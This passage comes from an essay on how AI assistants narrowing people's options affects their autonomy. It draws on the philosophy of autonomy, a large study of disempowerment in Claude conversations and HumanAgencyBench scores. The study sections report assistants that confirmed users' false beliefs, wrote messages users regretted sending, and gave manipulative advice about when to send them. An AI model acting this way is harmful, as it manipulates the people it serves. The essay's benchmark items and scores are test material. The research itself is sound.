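Raz's example of an inadequate range is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to stay alive. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he has only trivial choices left, so he can't lead his life on his own terms. Raz suggested testing adequacy by whether people's options let them use all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, imagining things and caring about others. People must also be free not to develop any of these capacities.

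Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that we should ask which options are best for a particular person (optimality) and not which are good enough for everyone (adequacy). Wall has three objections to Raz's test:

- An Old Order Amish community seems to pass it, since its members can move around, imagine and love, but Wall does not think such a community supports autonomy.
- It overlooks differences between people. Someone who has built a life around a family farm needs to be able to go on farming, which hardly matters to most other people. Wall calls such options *vital*.
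- If a person already has an adequate range and one more option would interest them, we still have a reason to offer it.

Wall's second objection matters for any measure that averages over users, because an average can obscure a large loss to a few people. If a career assistant never mentions farming, the few users to whom that option matters lose a great deal, even though most users lose nothing.

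A smaller or less varied set of options can be better. People sometimes choose to give up options, as the couple did when they decided to have a child. Some options also tempt people away from their own plans. For example, someone who asks an assistant to leave casinos out of a travel plan has fewer options but more control over the trip.

Philosophers disagree about whether losing a bad option matters. Raz thought that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that this claim is too strong. Wall discusses Paul Gauguin, who in one telling abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them was wrong, but without that option Gauguin could not have lived the life he had chosen. Wall therefore distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim on others to provide it. By this reasoning, an assistant that refuses to help with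 something wrong may narrow a person's options without wronging them.

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. A feed that exploits someone's weaknesses reduces authenticity. *Agency* means that the person can act on those beliefs, values and motives, which requires meaningful options. For example, a biased program that denies someone health care reduces their agency.

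A shortlist can improve a decision while reducing the person's autonomy. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes this as a dilemma. People who refuse AI help may become unable to act effectively as their choices multiply, while those who accept it may find that their priorities increasingly come from the system, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus proposes that assistants ask questions that help people think instead of steering them toward an answer.

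### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Satisfaction is the simplest measure of a shortlist, but it can mislead because people may adjust their preferences to fit what they can get. Jon Elster calls these *adaptive preferences* in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, and illustrates them with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfaction counted, keeping the grapes from the fox would do no harm, even though the fox stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the related objection that deprivation can distort people's judgements of their own well-being.

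A person can settle for second best without forming an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives the example of a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent for composing, she chooses philosophy. Her preferences haven't changed if she still prefers philosophy to law. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a fox that still thinks the grapes are sweet hasn't adapted its preferences if it gives up because the climb is too tiring.

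Enoch's distinction helps separate two ways an assistant's users can be satisfied with too little. The traveler who comes home content from Prague and has never heard of Ioannina is simply uninformed, and telling them about Ioannina might change their mind. Someone whose film agent never picks musicals might instead come to believe that they dislike musicals, in which case telling them about one may not change their mind.

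Prunkl proposes testing whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect critically on them. The test draws on the philosopher John Christman's view that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after such reflection. It is clearly better than counting clicks, and it would work for the traveler. It is less reliable for an adaptive preference, because the person's tastes have already changed by the time they reflect.

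Enoch argues that adaptive preferences fall short of autonomy only when injustice has shaped them. Losing interest in musicals because of a film agent would probably not count as a loss of autonomy. The case would be much stronger for a woman who stops wanting to be an engineer because every adviser, human or AI, has steered her toward lower-paid work.

### How often do conversations put autonomy at risk?

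Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for threats to autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, they call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an assistant to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that doesn't express their view, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they understand the plan and could have written the comment themselves.

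The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove conversations that had little to do with the question, then Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three problems. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe.

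The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An assistant might, for instance, confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. The other two severe problems were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

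These rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter a lot when a problem is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

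The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent, a user appeared to have done something at odds with their values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the assistant.

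User ratings were a poor guide to these problems. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that a user's actions or value judgements had gone against their values. People seem to rate an assistant lower once they notice a problem, so ratings are of little use for detecting problems that users never notice.

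Training on such ratings may therefore not solve the problem. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply scored highest by a *preference model*, a program that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Picking from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement.

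*Who's in Charge?* does not measure narrowing itself. An assistant that truthfully recommends one hotel out of a thousand would be rated "none" on all three scales, whatever it left out. The researchers leave for future work the cases where AI narrows the actions open to people. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same users would have judged better alone or after talking to a friend. It covers only Claude, and only one conversation at a time.

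### Testing the assistant's behavior

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants directly instead of studying their users. It covered six behaviors that the researchers expected to support a person's ability to shape their own future. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, then scored the replies of 25 assistants. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault, down to 0.

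| Behavior | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual value, such as caring about palindromes more than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
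| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

In one test, a student asked for help understanding a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment scored 10. Another, which explained the answer and asked no questions, scored 0 because its faults added up to 18 points.

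No developer scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's and 17.8 percent for xAI's. But on accepting unusual values, Anthropic's models came last, at 25.1 percent, and Meta's came first, at 56.2 percent. Newer models did not always score higher. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 percent for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent.

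These scores depend on which behaviors the researchers think support agency, and people disagree about that. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, one person's ratings agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The ratings from o3 agreed with the average person's at 0.58. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for these raters, but their average opinion isn't a standard of what is right. For example, an experienced user may prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, and someone may sensibly want an AI companion.

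The tests also stop after one reply to an imaginary user, so they can't show how real users are affected. None of the six behaviors concerns how many alternatives the assistant mentions or which it omits. An assistant could leave a decision about a job to the user and still describe only two of five good options. Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and advise developers not to train models to maximize its scores. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence is consistent with their results. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models scored relatively low on user agency, including on giving information in a way that preserves autonomy.

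Both *Who's in Charge?* and HumanAgencyBench could miss influence that builds up slowly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that only talks gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it. For example, a person who asks what to say to their boss might change half of the first draft but send the fiftieth unread. Each draft may look harmless by itself, and testing either one alone would not show that the person now has less control.

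### Comparing the measures on three cases

Six measures could help to distinguish useful narrowing from a loss of autonomy:

- the *spread* of the options or choices;
- *counterfactual harm*, or right answers that the system turns into wrong ones;
- *reachability*, or whether the person can still get an omitted option;
- *empowerment*, or the person's influence over what happens next;
- *informed endorsement*, or whether the person still approves after learning what the system left out;
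- *range and skill after withdrawal*, or what the person considers and can do once the AI is gone.

The comparison below applies the measures to a doctor's shortlist of diagnoses, an agent that picks films and an assistant that drafts a message to a partner. This analysis is not an established test, and the numbers in its examples are invented. Each case has a helpful version and a harmful one that look alike from outside, so a good measure should give different results for the two.

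### A doctor's shortlist of diagnoses

Suppose a program reduces twenty possible diagnoses to three. The narrowing is helpful if the patient's illness is among the three, and harmful if it isn't but the doctor would have thought of it without the program.

Counterfactual harm distinguishes the two versions well, because a later test can confirm what the patient had. Spread within a list doesn't distinguish them, since both lists have three entries. It could even be higher for the worse list, because three unrelated diseases are more diverse than three plausible explanations of the same cough. Spread across doctors is more useful, because if every doctor in a hospital relies on the same program, a second opinion may repeat the first one's mistake.

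Suppose each diagnosis on a list leads to a different treatment. A doctor choosing freely among twenty diagnoses has about 4.3 bits of empowerment, and one choosing among three has about 1.6, so the longer list scores higher even when the shorter one is better. The ranking may reverse if we measure the patient's empowerment a year later, since a patient who has recovered can do more. The result therefore depends on whose empowerment we measure, and over what period.

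Reachability measures whether the doctor can bring back a missing diagnosis, perhaps by entering another symptom or opening the full list. This helps only a doctor who suspects that something is missing. Informed endorsement has a similar weakness. A doctor who sees the seventeen omitted diagnoses may approve of omitting them all because the program rated them as unlikely, and learn only later that one of them was right.

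Skill after withdrawal matters partly because it affects how much harm researchers measure. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the shortlist turned 5 of a doctor's 60 right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the doctor loses practice after years with the program and would now get only 50 right alone, including just 2 of those 5. The measured harm falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, though the doctor makes the same mistakes with the program as before. Researchers therefore need to record how well doctors did before the program arrived, or regularly test them without it.

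*Who's in Charge?* uses doctors to explain how power over someone's options can be compatible with their autonomy. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their health. Whether this disempowers a patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest. Counterfactual harm is a suitable measure for judging the diagnosis, but the choice of treatment also depends on the patient's values, so it needs the patient's informed endorsement.

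### An agent that picks films

Suppose an agent picks a western for a viewer every Friday. This narrowing is helpful if the viewer has seen many kinds of films and likes westerns best. It is harmful if the viewer happened to start with two westerns and the agent has never tried anything else.

The viewer's choices vary equally little in both versions. Counterfactual harm is hard to define, because no film is the correct choice. Researchers could ask whether the viewer would have enjoyed their own pick more, but the viewer's ratings might reflect tastes that the agent has already influenced.

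Reachability measures whether the viewer could get a musical by asking for one or by rating a few. If no request works, the agent is closing off options, at least within that service. But if both viewers use the same agent, musicals may be equally reachable for both, in which case this measure can't tell them apart.

Empowerment depends on whether the agent responds to the viewer at all. Wall, drawing on an idea of Sen's, describes a person who gets everything they would have chosen but has no control over whether they get it, and thinks such a life lacks something. Enoch similarly distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments (*nonalienation*) from having the last word (*sovereignty*). An agent that predicts a viewer's taste perfectly but ignores their requests could provide nonalienation without sovereignty. But most people would probably be glad to give up the last word on a single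 film, so low empowerment isn't much of a loss in that case.

Informed endorsement distinguishes the two viewers better than a satisfaction survey does, because people judge their agents after seeing some of what the agents left out. Suppose 100 people say in a survey that they are happy with their agents. Researchers then show them trailers for the kinds of films their agents have left out, and 20 say they would rather have had some of those.

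The other 80 may include people with adaptive preferences. To find them, researchers could turn the agents off for a month, give these people a varied selection and see what they choose afterward. If 15 of the 80 keep watching other kinds of films, their earlier approval was less informed than it seemed. The researchers still couldn't tell whether the month had revealed an old taste or created a new one, since people may need exposure to a style before they enjoy it. Comparing the results with how varied each person's viewing was before they had an agent would help.

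### A message to a partner

In the last case, someone asks an assistant to write to their partner after an argument. The message could be identical in the helpful and harmful versions of this case. In the helpful version, the person knows they want to apologize but can't find the words. In the harmful version, the person doesn't know what they want, and the assistant decides an apology is best and writes one, which the person sends unchanged.

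Reachability is nearly useless here because, in both versions, the person could get an angry message, a funny one or a request for more time just by asking. Measuring spread can show that thousands of people are sending similar apologies, which may matter to the partners who receive them, but it can't show which senders meant what they sent. Measuring counterfactual harm would require a correct message to compare against. Regret can partly substitute for that comparison, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so researchers would need to compare regret over messages written with and without AI.

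Manipulation might even raise a user's empowerment score. Some of the advice in *Who's in Charge?* included psychological manipulation and told users exactly when to send a message, such as after waiting three or four hours. If such tactics work, they increase the user's influence over what happens next at the partner's expense. A measure of empowerment would detect this only if it also included the partner.

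The person's approval of the draft doesn't show whether the narrowing was helpful either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice over whether to use something an AI made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. Informed endorsement has to begin before the draft appears and cover what the person wants to do, as well as whether to use the text. The assistant could first ask whether the person wants to apologize, explain, disagree or wait. The person whose options were helpfully narrowed would answer at once, while the person who had lost autonomy would have to think about it. Researchers could then ask both people a week later whether the message said what they meant.

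How well people can do a task after they stop using the assistant also matters. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to understand the world, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Someone with GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Talking honestly to a partner is different, because an assistant can't take over a face-to-face conversation. The study describes users who returned for each new reply without learning to communicate for themselves. Someone who wanted help with one difficult apology should still be able to have the next conversation alone.

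### Which combination works?

| Measure | Diagnoses | Films | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Can favor a worse list | Shows that picks are alike, but not why | Shows that many people's messages are alike |
| Counterfactual harm | Detects a missing right answer | Has no right answer to use | Has no right answer to use |
| Reachability | Shows whether the doctor can recover an omission | Shows whether other films are available on request | Passes almost any draft |
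| Empowerment | Depends on whose influence counts, and when | Shows whether the agent responds, but little is at stake | Can reward manipulation |
| Informed endorsement | Weak until a test confirms the illness | Detects ignorance, but can miss adapted tastes | Detects a message the sender didn't mean |
| Range and skill after withdrawal | Shows whether the doctor can still work alone | Can reveal adapted tastes | Shows whether the person can still speak for themselves |

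No single measure separates the helpful and harmful versions in all three cases. The best combination depends on what makes a result good. A diagnosis is right or wrong as a matter of fact, so counterfactual harm should come first, along with a full list that the doctor can open and regular tests of the doctor's unaided skill. The choice of a film depends on the viewer's taste, so informed endorsement should come first, followed by a period with other films to check for adaptation. A message is good partly because it says what the sender means, so it needs the sender's informed endorsement before and after sending, and a test of whether the sender can manage without the assistant.

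Every combination of measures should therefore include informed endorsement and a test after the system is withdrawn, though for diagnoses the most important endorsement is the patient's approval of the treatment. The two measures compensate for each other's weaknesses. Endorsement can miss a preference that has adapted to the system, but a period without the system may reveal it. A test after withdrawal can show that someone has lost a skill or narrowed their range, but not whether they mind. For example, a viewer who learns from an agent that they love westerns may rightly watch fewer kinds of films for the rest of their life.

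Spread is still useful as a warning. It is easy to calculate from outputs alone, so a company could monitor it for millions of users and investigate when it falls. Empowerment is better suited to assistants that change what a person can physically do, like the robot that clears a hallway, than to those that suggest a diagnosis, a film or a sentence.

The recommended tests would also take time. A person who delegates a choice to save effort won't want to review everything the assistant left out, and most choices don't justify it. Researchers could instead test a sample of users, paying more attention to choices about health, work and relationships than to choices about films. But a sample could miss the few people for whom an omitted option is vital in Wall's sense, so an assistant would still need to let each user say which options it should never leave out.
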